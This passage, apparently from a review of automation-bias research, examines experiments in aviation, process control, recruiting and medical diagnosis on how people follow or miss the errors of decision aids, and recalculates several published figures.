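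Students differed widely in how often they followed the aid's wrong directives. Only one resisted all six, while 23.1% followed every one. Students with the aid followed the moving target no more accurately than those without it and rated the session as equally difficult, so these measures gave no evidence that relying on the aid saved effort.

The students did not overrate the aid's accuracy either. Their average estimates were too low for both its announcements (about 81%) and its directives. Overestimating the aid's accuracy therefore can't explain the average student's errors, although beliefs about its accuracy may still explain why some students made more errors than others.

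Skitka's table contradicts her text on whether students who thought the aid more reliable made more errors. In the table, students who thought the aid often gave wrong directives made fewer omission errors (a correlation of −0.35) and fewer commission errors (−0.44), so those who thought it more reliable made more errors. In the text, Skitka concluded that those who thought the aid most reliable were least likely to make errors, and she called the overall picture "somewhat contradictory".

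The contradiction disappears if the table is right. Commission errors also correlated with the belief that the aid improved accuracy (0.59) and with the feeling that it had taken over responsibility for the task (0.66), so all three correlations would fit the idea that people who expect more from an aid check it less. The most likely explanation is that Skitka treated a high estimate of the aid's failures as a high estimate of its reliability. However, students gave their estimates after the trials, so catching the aid's mistakes may have lowered some students' opinion of it.

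The text also gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unflagged events as 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses out of six implies 59% accuracy. The 65% figure matches the share of wrong directives they followed.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the journal version of the study, has an abstract that makes the aid look worse than the full results do. The abstract states that unaided participants "out-performed" those with the aid on a monitoring task, but omits that the aided students scored higher overall. Aviation Today repeated this emphasis for the industry. It reported that aided students had error rates of 65% when the aid gave a false prompt and 41% when it missed an event, while unaided students had an error rate of 3% on the missed events, and it concluded that the disparity should set off alarm bells. Those figures are correct for the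 events on which the aid failed, but a pilot who read only them would think that the aid had made the students worse at the task overall.

### Ignoring contrary evidence or never looking for it

A student who obeys a false alarm may have looked at the gauge and dismissed it, or may never have looked. To find out which, Skitka ran three studies that gave students the conflicting information directly. Students read a short scenario in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, with the reliability of each stated as a percentage, and chose which to follow. If they still favoured the computer, they would be discounting the gauges; if not, the errors in the flight task would more likely come from a failure to look.

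In the airplane scenario, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning that engine off, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, across which the computer and the gauges were each right 50%, 80% or 90% of the time and the nearest airport was close or far away.

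Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so students followed the computer in 50.5% of their choices. When one source was more reliable, the great majority of students chose it, whether it was the computer or the gauges.

Individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33 rather than zero, which Skitka took as a sign that some people systematically prefer computers and others prefer gauges. But the preference may be very weak, because students could have produced these scores by using it only to break ties. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges were more reliable in six, and the two were equally reliable in the other six. A student who always followed the more reliable source would score +0.33 by choosing the computer in every tie, or −0.33 by choosing the gauges.

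Both sources in this scenario called for turning off an engine. In the flight task, however, the aid usually recommended an action when the gauges indicated that students should do nothing, or do something else. The students might have followed the aid because they preferred acting to waiting. Two further scenarios tested this by having one source recommend action while the other indicated that nothing was wrong.

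In the car scenario, 69 students imagined driving home late at night. For half of them, the car's computer reported that the engine was overheating and told them to stop, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed the problem and the computer found nothing. Overall, students favoured neither source. In a safe neighbourhood, they tended to follow whichever one indicated they should stop, sometimes even if it was the less reliable source. In a dangerous neighbourhood, where stopping was risky, this preference disappeared.

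In the nuclear scenario, which reversed the risk, 61 students decided whether to shut down a reactor that might be overheating. In half of the choices, failing to act could release radioactivity. On average, students followed the computer about 68% of the time when it recommended a shutdown, but only about 31% of the time when it reported that all was well (percentages converted from average scores). Their preference for shutting down was stronger when inaction could endanger the public.

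The false fire warning gave the pilots the same kind of choice as the reactor problem with a health hazard. One source called for action, the others implied that none was needed, and doing nothing about a real fire could be disastrous. The pilots may therefore have agreed with the computer partly because they preferred to act, and any sufficiently alarming source could have triggered that preference. But it can't explain omission errors, where people fail to act, or the wrong shutdowns in the 1992 study, where both sources pointed to a damaged engine.

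Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't look for contrary evidence. The scenarios support this only indirectly, because they show what people do once they have the evidence. Students could also give the scenarios their full attention and had exact reliability figures, and pilots in a cockpit have neither advantage. A pilot who sees a normal gauge during a fire alarm may still discount it, as some participants did with contrary readings in Manzey and colleagues' experiments.

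### How advice changes the search

Suggestions can also change how people work on a problem when the advice is good, and a count of errors would not reveal this. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, reroute simulated flights around bad weather. The pilots thought aloud as they worked, in three groups of ten:

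- One group could only sketch routes point by point, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time.
- Another could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route that met them.
- For the third, the computer also put its own suggestion on the screen at the start of each case.

In one case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way east from Portland. All 30 pilots went around it to the north. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it suggested, which turned south close to the edge of the storm. Of the ten who sketched their own routes, two chose that one and six kept farther from the storm. Six of the ten sketchers worked out more than one route in detail, compared with two of the other 20 pilots.

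The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, but a storm can move farther than predicted. Pilots who sketched their own routes often allowed for this. One said while planning, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go." Pilots who were given a suggested route mostly looked at it on a map of the whole country, saw that it cleared the storm, and accepted it.

Layton and colleagues considered calling these pilots overreliant but rejected the label as "rather shallow" and gave a more specific explanation. Pilots who sketched their own route had to choose each leg separately. To choose the leg near the storm, they enlarged that part of the map, saw how little room there was and began to wonder about the forecast. Pilots who started with a finished route never had to choose that leg, so they weren't prompted to wonder about the forecast.

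This explanation can apply even to pilots who are neither lazy nor trusting, because an aid that supplies a complete answer removes the steps during which they would have noticed a problem. Nine out of ten pilots who had asked for the route accepted it, as did nine out of ten who found it already on the screen.

Both northern routes were reasonable, so nobody made a mistake in this case. In another case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, pilots with a suggested route did better. Every pilot could pass a storm to the north with a tailwind or to the south against a headwind. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Nineteen of the other 20 pilots went north.

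The advantage came from the computer's suggestion rather than from a closer look at the winds. Seven of the ten sketchers and seven of the ten pilots who saw a suggestion at the start opened the wind display, but only three of the ten who had to request a suggestion did. Nine of those last ten still took the more efficient northern route because the computer had suggested it.

### Wrong advice about ice

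Icing gives pilots less time to plan, and following a wrong diagnosis can make things worse. Ice can make either the wings or the tail lose lift, and the two problems call for nearly opposite control movements. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches involving ice. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display that showed the aircraft's condition, and nine had a command display that showed them what to do.

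| | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Accurate aid | 18% |
| Inaccurate aid | 89% |

Accurate information lowered the stall rate by 12 percentage points, and inaccurate information raised it by 59. One wrong message therefore added about as many stalls as five correct ones prevented. At those rates, the aid would have to be right more than about 83% of the time to reduce stalls overall. That is close to the 80% in Skitka's flight task, though this may be a coincidence. Pilots who learned that an aid was often wrong might stop following it, which would limit the damage.

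Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information did the most harm with command displays and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. A pilot with a status display still has to choose a response, and so has another chance to notice that the message doesn't fit the aircraft's behaviour. A command removes that step, much as a finished route did for Layton's pilots. Sarter and Schroeder suggested that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

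The experiment is a better measure of the harm from wrong advice than of whether the pilots were careless. Under time pressure and in unfamiliar icing conditions, they may have had little usable information that contradicted the aid. A pilot who could not tell which part of the aircraft was failing might reasonably have followed it.

### Students, simulators and planted failures

Experience does not seem to protect people from wrong advice. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) described parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both groups, those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between pilots' performance and the amount or type of flying they had done.

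The student experiments are useful for testing what causes errors, but not for estimating how common errors are. Students missed 41% of unflagged events and pilots missed 55% of automation failures, but this doesn't show that pilots were less vigilant. The pilots flew a realistic aircraft with many systems to watch, and the automation failures may have been harder to spot than a gauge in a red zone. Responses to the false fire alarm are even less suitable for estimating a general error rate, because each pilot faced only one, and an unusually convincing or frightening alarm could have fooled everyone.

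The size of an effect also depends on which failures the experimenters planted. Mosier and colleagues chose an alarm that demanded immediate action, and Skitka chose events that students almost never got wrong without the aid. Both choices make the aid's influence easy to see. The aid would probably have changed fewer decisions if its errors had been less urgent or had fallen on cases that people often got wrong anyway.

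Simulator and laboratory experiments may exaggerate automation bias because mistakes in them, such as shutting down a healthy engine, put no one in danger. Real danger gives people more reason to check the automated advice, although it can also rush them into acting before they have checked it.

The frequency of failures may have the opposite effect. The aid in Skitka's experiment gave wrong advice or missed an event 12 times in 67 minutes, and she had warned the students that it was fallible. An airline pilot may fly for years without seeing a false fire warning. If uneventful use wears down attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey proposed, that pilot has had far more opportunity to stop checking than a student has in an hour.

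## Experiments that vary how reliable or how capable the system is

To learn whether people check better systems less, experimenters have to give them systems of different quality, because the finding that people in simulators follow wrong advice doesn't answer this by itself. Experimenters can then measure what share of each system's failures people catch, which reflects their vigilance, and how many errors remain in the finished work.

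### Constant and changing reliability

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people play a simplified flight game in which they steered, managed fuel and watched engine gauges. Automation corrected most gauge faults, and participants had to notice and correct the ones it missed. For some participants the automation corrected a constant share of the faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others it switched between these two rates every ten minutes.

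Participants caught 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. When they only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the failures. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were also attending to steering and fuel.

The 1993 experiment found no statistically significant difference in detection between the two constant reliability rates, so it did not show that people monitor a more reliable system less. However, May and colleagues (1993) and Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) found that people caught a smaller share of failures when the automation was more reliable.

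Detection rates alone are a poor measure of the final result, because the two systems left people with very different numbers of failures to catch. The table applies the published rates to 100 gauge faults, on the assumption that the 33% detection rate holds at both levels of constant reliability and the 82% rate at both levels of the changing system.

| Automation | Faults it leaves uncorrected | Share people catch | Faults nobody corrects |
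|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 87.5% reliable | 12.5 | 33% | 8.4 |
| Constant, 56.25% reliable | 43.8 | 33% | 29.3 |
| Switching between the two | 28.1 | 82% | 5.1 |

Even if people with the better constant system had stopped looking at the gauges altogether, only 12.5 faults would have remained, fewer than half as many as with the worse one. By this calculation, the switching system left fewer faults than the better constant system, even though it was less reliable on average, because people watched it so much more closely.

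### One failure after a long run of success

The automation in the flight game failed every few minutes, much more often than most automated products in service. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) used the same game with a single failure in a 30-minute session. More of the participants doing all three jobs noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. Timing made no difference to those who only watched the gauges.

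Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested professional air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked, the controllers detected conflicts better with it than without it. But when it failed to point out a conflict, they were less likely to detect that conflict than when they worked without the aid.

Manzey and colleagues tested whether people are more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid after a longer run of correct ones. They had 88 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, the aid diagnosed the fault and repaired it if the student agreed. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking to display tank levels, flow rates and graphs for ten seconds each, so the software recorded what they had looked at.

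The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. Half of the students had also seen it make a mistake at the start. The table shows how many students accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier mistake | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing the aid make an early mistake cut the students' error rate from about 20% to 4.5%. The length of the successful run had no significant effect. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, fewer accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 successes than after five. Parasuraman and Manzey's loop predicts the opposite, but the numbers are small, and two hours is a short time for carelessness to develop.

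Students who had seen the early mistake needed about 20 correct diagnoses before their trust returned to its starting level, but they did not check less as their trust recovered. They opened 97.4% of the readings needed to test a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% among students who had seen no mistake.

Students could open a reading without taking it in, so both figures may overstate their vigilance. Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading they needed, so their clicks alone would have suggested careful checking. When the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been, four of these five could not answer correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow was much lower. Their memories resemble those of the airline pilots who recalled signs of an engine fire that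 had never appeared.

### Automation that does more of the task

A system can also become more capable by taking over more of the work. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied how much an aid did in a simulated military command task. Some participants had an aid that only organised information, and others had one of three aids that supported the decision itself. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of the results, every aid improved decisions when it was accurate. When an aid was wrong, people decided less accurately than they did without help, and accuracy fell most when the aid recommended a single best option.

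Rovira and colleagues compared aids that were right 60% and 80% of the time. With the more reliable aids, wrong advice did more harm when the aid supported the decision than when it only organised information, but with the less reliable aids the harm was about equal. This suggests that people rely most on recommendations from systems that are usually right.

In another experiment with the life-support simulator, Manzey and colleagues found weaker evidence that the amount of automation matters. They divided 56 students into four groups of 14. One group had no aid, and the other three had aids that gave the same diagnoses. One aid gave only the diagnosis, another also listed the necessary repairs, and the third carried out the repairs once the student confirmed the plan. After 18 correct diagnoses, all three aids gave a wrong one.

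| What the aid did | Students who got this fault wrong |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosed | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosed and listed repairs | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosed, listed and carried out repairs | 5 of 14 |

Having an aid made a large difference on this one fault, but the aid's level of automation had no significant effect. The most automated aid reduced checking. Students who used it issued a correct repair order after about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other aids, even though all the aids gave the same diagnoses. They also skipped more of the steps needed to check the most complicated faults, particularly steps that involved adjusting the system and seeing how it responded. The reduced checking did not lead students to accept more errors, but the experiment included only one wrong diagnosis and 14 students in each group, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

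All of the aids still improved total performance. Students with an aid diagnosed nearly 100% of the ordinary faults correctly, compared with 91% for students without one. Over the three blocks in which the aids were available, including the fault that the aid misdiagnosed, about 98% of diagnoses were correct with an aid and 91% without.

### The cost of a breakdown

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Few of the original reports gave the size of their effects, so the analysts ranked the systems within each experiment by how much they automated, ranked the results by whether they differed significantly, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that results improved with each increase in automation, and −1 means that they worsened with each increase.

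The system's capability had an average correlation of +0.51 with routine performance, across 16 experiments, and −0.34 with performance after the automation broke down, across nine. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall.

The second figure comes from breakdowns, in which the automation stopped entirely and people had to do its job by hand. Poor performance in that situation may mean that they had lost practice or lost track of what the system was doing, as Bainbridge feared. It does not show whether they would have noticed wrong advice, so the figure does not measure automation bias.

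Another combined measure, people's awareness of the situation, comes closer to capturing automation bias, because the analysts counted omission and commission errors as signs of poor awareness. Its correlation with the degree of automation was −0.29 across 11 experiments. Awareness fell with more automation in five of them, did not change in four and rose in two.

The meta-analysis is best known for claiming that the trade-off is steepest where automation begins to help choose an action. Six experiments compared systems that did this with systems that only gathered or analysed information. Helping to choose an action had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. A designer might conclude that automation becomes dangerous when it starts to recommend what to do.

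However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. They were Manzey and colleagues' experiment with 56 students, which scored −0.816, and an earlier one by members of the same Berlin group, which scored −1. The other seven experiments with breakdown data average only about −0.17.

The experiment with 56 students also found the loss in performance at a different stage of automation, when the aid carried out repairs rather than when it began recommending them. In the last block, all the students worked without an aid. Those who had received only diagnoses, and those who had also received lists of repairs, controlled the oxygen level better than they had at the start. Only the students whose aid had carried out the repairs did slightly worse. The score of −0.816 is exactly what the ranking method gives when two of three systems tie and the most automated one does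 worst.

Even that loss was limited to how well students kept the oxygen level steady, and did not affect how quickly or accurately they diagnosed faults. The ranking method does not show such differences, because it counts a small significant effect as much as a large one. An experiment that compares just two systems can score only −1, 0 or +1.

### Does the trade-off hold for experts?

Jamieson and Skraaning argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the meta-analysis tells designers little about complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and one of those four used military personnel working outside their expertise. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale simulator with four levels of automated procedures. More automation improved the operators'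 awareness of the situation but did not improve their routine performance or reduce their workload.

The correlation between automation and routine performance averages about 0.04 across these five experiments. Removing the original four from the meta-analysis raises its average correlation from 0.51 to about 0.66. More automation therefore seems to benefit students doing laboratory tasks much more dependably than people doing complex work.

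The objection is weaker on the harm from failures. Of the five experiments, only Metzger and Parasuraman's study of controllers reports a result for performance after a breakdown, and that result was zero. The other four can't show that failures do no extra harm. Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that one of these, the nuclear experiment, had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, and Jamieson and Skraaning's table lists no breakdown result for that experiment.

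An aid's mistakes can also harm experts' performance in ways that the breakdown figures leave out, as happened with the controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's study and the pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that real workplaces can be described as having "more" or "less" automation. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had trained pilots to use a fixed ranking of automation levels. Several airlines dropped this approach because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that can't be ranked. If systems can't be ranked, a correlation based on their rank has no clear meaning for their designers.

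### How unreliable an aid can be before it does harm

An aid that is wrong often enough will do more harm than good. If a correct output raises people's accuracy by *b* percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by *h*, the aid improves accuracy overall only when its reliability is above *h*/(*b* + *h*). In the life-support experiment with 56 students, correct diagnoses raised accuracy by about nine points and the wrong one lowered it by about 36, so the threshold was 36/45, or 80%. It was also 80% in Skitka's flight task, and 83% in the icing experiment.

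Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled earlier experiments on diagnostic aids and put the point lower, at about 70%. At that level, one wrong output does as much harm as 2.3 correct ones do good. One likely reason for the gap is that the other three calculations assume people rely on an aid equally no matter how often it fails, when in practice they learn to discount a poor one. If they discounted it perfectly, no aid would make their decisions worse, because they could ignore it.

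The 70% figure is a useful warning, but it isn't a minimum reliability that applies to every aid and user. An aid that is right 75% of the time can help someone who would be right 60% of the time alone, but it is of little use to someone who would be right 95% of the time unless its output shows which cases to recheck.

Two equally reliable aids can also affect people differently, depending on which mistakes they make. For example, two aids might each judge 100 encounters between drones, 50 of them on a collision course, and be right 80 times. The first misses 20 collisions and never raises a false alarm, so its alarms are always right, but it is right only 50 of the 70 times it stays silent. The second raises 20 false alarms and never misses a collision, so it is always right when it stays silent, but only 50 of its 70 alarms are right.

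Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, gave 68 participants in a simulated drone task aids that tended either to miss collisions or to raise false alarms, and made both kinds of mistake equally noticeable. Participants responded to alarms more often when the aid tended to miss collisions, and relied on its silence more when it tended to raise false alarms. In both cases they relied on the more dependable signal, which is sensible. Their trust ratings fell by similar amounts with either aid, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the difference in behavior.

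These results suggest that improving an aid can change which errors people make. Fewer false alarms give people more reason to obey the aid's alarms, and they may make more errors when an alarm is wrong. Fewer misses give people more reason to relax when the aid is silent, and they may overlook the problems it fails to flag.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Most of these experiments used simulated control rooms and vehicles. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested the same idea on office work. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge which of 44 job applicants had strong enough mathematical ability for an interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

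Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with an AI that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. They judged four applicants alone, then eight with the AI, if they had one, and got feedback on each of those eight decisions. The main results come from the last 32 applicants, for whom they got no feedback.

His hypothesis came from a mathematical version of the checking rule, in which recruiters investigate an application only when they are unsure enough of the AI's answer to justify the effort. The model assumes that investigation always finds the truth, so a better AI can lead to worse decisions if recruiters investigate less.

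Much as the model predicts, the recruiters followed the 85% AI more often than the 75% AI and spent less time on each application. They also clicked on fewer sections, though the difference in time was clearer. This is good evidence that people put less effort into checking an AI they believe to be better.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the worse AI made more accurate assessments than those with the better one, but the difference was significant on only one of his two measures, a ten-point scale that also reflected how confident the recruiters were. The difference was not significant for whether they made the right choice about an interview.

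Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, used the paper's regression results to estimate how often each group chose correctly.

| Recruiters' help | AI alone | Recruiters' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Worse AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The recruiters did about equally well with either AI, and slightly better than those who worked alone. Those with the better AI would have done best by accepting every recommendation, which would have raised their accuracy by more than ten points. They rejected less advice than the group with the worse AI, but their extra mistakes came from rejecting good advice, so it is hard to describe them as too trusting.

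The model's assumption about investigation explains much of the mismatch. More effort is valuable only if it helps people tell good advice from bad, and even a close reading of an application was far from certain to reveal the applicant's ability. Recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time.

Dell'Acqua also estimated that following the AI more often lowered accuracy in the group with the better AI. He based this estimate on a comparison of the randomly assigned groups, since assignment changed how often people followed the advice. But assignment also changed their effort and the quality of the advice, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of following it.

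He found that more experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones when using the worse AI, but did worse than them when using the better and perfect AIs. The more experienced recruiters were more inclined to use their own judgment whatever the AI's quality, which helped when the AI was only slightly better than they were but hurt their performance when it was perfect.

Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the instructions varied in more than the percentage. They said the better AI performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the worse one performed "well" and made "some". The recruiters may have been reacting to this wording. Collins is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

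### Doctors with a failing heart-sound aid

The recruiters all knew how good their AI was, but in practice a system can get worse without its users being told, for instance because the patients or the recording equipment have changed. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a decline in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants, 18 final-year medical students and 30 practising doctors, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal.

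An AI system suggested a classification for every recording. The instructions gave its accuracy as 96%, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In those last ten, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer. The accuracy of these first answers did not change significantly, so the recordings had not become noticeably harder. From the second block on, participants did worse after seeing the AI's advice than without it. The harm appeared somewhere between 90% and 60% reliability, which fits the estimate that an aid stops helping at about 70%.

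Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline without prompting. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said it had become less reliable. Participants still rejected its advice more often than not in the last block, where the advice was always wrong. They corrected many individual errors without realising that the system as a whole was failing.

In the first block, participants were 81% accurate and the AI was 90% accurate, so they would have done better by accepting all its recommendations. By the end, they would have done better by ignoring it. Participants were moderately willing to disagree with the AI throughout, which was too much when it was reliable and too little after it became less reliable. Most could not tell that its reliability had changed.

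The AI's decline was harder for the doctors to detect than the falling percentages suggest. A doctor who is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time should expect to disagree with it in about two of every ten cases, if their errors are independent. At 60% reliability, they will disagree in about four. Four or more disagreements would happen by chance about one time in six even with a 96% system, so they are weak evidence of a fault. If the AI is always wrong, they will disagree in about eight cases, which would happen by chance with a 96% system only about once in 5,000 blocks. A doctor who kept count should therefore have become suspicious in the last block, but not necessarily before it.

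Participants who disagree with the AI also can't tell from the disagreement alone whether they or the AI is wrong. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants' confidence in their first answers fell over the session, although those answers stayed just as accurate. Their trust in the AI also fell, but more slowly. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to question their own judgment before they questioned the system.

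This may also explain why changing reliability made people vigilant in the 1993 flight game but not here. When the automation in the game failed, anyone who looked could see that a gauge stayed outside its normal range. The AI's wrong classification of a heart sound looked just like a right one, and the doctors could check it only against their own hearing.

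## Experiments with clinicians using diagnostic and prescribing aids

Clinicians can check many medical aids only against their own judgment, as with the AI in the heart-sound trial. Other aids, such as software that warns about prescriptions, give advice that anyone can check by looking it up. Researchers have tested clinicians with wrong output from both kinds and report rates of automation bias from about 7% to 80%, with much of the variation due to differences in what they counted.

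### Cancers that the aid left unmarked

Computer-aided detection software marks possible signs of cancer on mammograms (breast X-rays) so that the person reading the film doesn't overlook them. An early product, R2 ImageChecker, marked about 90% of cancers but put about two marks on the average case, so most of its marks were false. In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the software. On average, it made no significant difference to how many women they recalled for further tests, either among women with cancer or among those without.

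An earlier trial of software that marks possible cancers on mammograms included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied such misses using 60 new cases, half of them cancers. The software had left nine of the 30 cancers unmarked and had marked only the wrong places on another 11. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged these cases with the software's marks, and nobody told them that it missed cancers far more often than before. They recalled only 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were just hard, the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same films without the marks.

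| Cases | Correct decisions with the aid | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, falsely marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

The fall from 46% to 21% suggests that missing marks caused omission errors, but 25 points may overstate the effect. Readers with the aid also recalled fewer healthy women and fewer of the correctly marked cancers, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. If the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers measures the greater reluctance to recall, missing marks account for about 16 of the 25 points.

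Six experienced readers reviewed the films knowing the correct answers, and their comments led the researchers to classify six cancers as probably undetectable. Of the other cancers that the aid left unmarked, the study's readers recalled 33% when using the aid and 54% without it.

The readers had good reason to find an unmarked film reassuring. In each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial, only one or two of the unmarked cases were cancers, while six to 11 were healthy. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Few readers seem to have noticed the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than before, because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

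Alberdi and colleagues could not tell whether readers had stopped searching unmarked films too early or had seen something suspicious and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. A later eye-tracking study supports the first explanation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when an AI system wrongly indicated that nothing was there, readers spent less time looking and their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%.

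### Why false marks did less harm

In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) examined whether readers had simply ignored the software, a question the original trial had left unanswered. They used the paper forms for 59 of the cancer cases to trace which spots each reader had marked. Every reader had judged the same films with and without the aid, so each could serve as their own baseline.

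In the 45 cases that at least one reader had missed, a correct mark raised the chance that a reader would judge a cancerous spot suspicious by 2.0 percentage points, and the lack of one lowered it by 3.7 points. The software had correctly marked 48 of these spots but not the other 34, so the average effect was close to zero even though the readers had not ignored the marks.

Evidence of commission errors was weak. When the software marked a harmless spot, readers were 12.3 points more likely to note it on their forms, but only 4.9 points more likely to judge it suspicious. They recalled a woman with cancer because of the wrong spot 196 times with the aid and 196 times without it. This analysis left out healthy women, whom false marks could harm most. In the 2004 experiment, however, readers with the aid were slightly better at clearing healthy women whose films had false marks.

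Readers who see about two marks on every case soon learn that most marks are false alarms. Like the participants in Jackson and colleagues' drone task, they seem to have relied on the software's more dependable signal, which here was the absence of a mark.

### When the aid suggests the answer

Newer aids often suggest a diagnosis rather than just marking a spot for the reader to interpret. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A simulated AI suggested a category for each one. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the AI's first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

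| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the first row, inexperienced radiologists were 60 points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones. That gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, and the size of each is unknown because nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions. If inexperienced radiologists could have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If the mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder than the rest, the harm was even smaller.

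Radiologists whose accuracy was 20% when the suggestion was wrong may have followed fewer than 80% of the wrong suggestions. BI-RADS has several categories, so someone who rejects a wrong suggestion can still choose another wrong category.

The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists reason to trust the system more than it later deserved. An aid that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on the last 40 mammograms, has less than a 3% chance of getting its first ten cases right. The experiment therefore shows how radiologists respond when a system that has looked excellent starts making frequent mistakes, which is a harsher test than a steady error rate.

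### Prescriptions that anyone could check

Prescribing alerts are easier to check than an X-ray reading. In an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students had a drug reference built into the prescribing software. The experimenters told them to double-check the alerts and to trust the reference if the two disagreed. Even so, the students withheld a safe medicine in most of the scenarios with a false alarm, which they seldom did without alerts.

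Some participants may have heeded the warnings out of caution rather than trust in the software, since withholding a drug can feel safer than ignoring a warning. But caution can't explain why participants also missed more of the dangerous prescriptions when the software failed to warn about them. A clinical pharmacist had rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

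Correct alerts cut the share of dangerous prescriptions that students missed from 49.1% to 8.3%. If withholding a safe drug counts as heavily as prescribing a dangerous one, the experiment's results imply that the software would reduce errors overall only if it was right in more than about 67% of scenarios. This threshold is close to Wickens and Dixon's estimate of 70%.

Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi (2019) found that people did less to check that a prescription was safe when they had alerts. When the alerts were wrong, those who checked less made more errors. This fits the view that commission errors often happen because people fail to check, although people who check more may also be more careful in other ways.

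### Electrocardiograms and the pooled estimate

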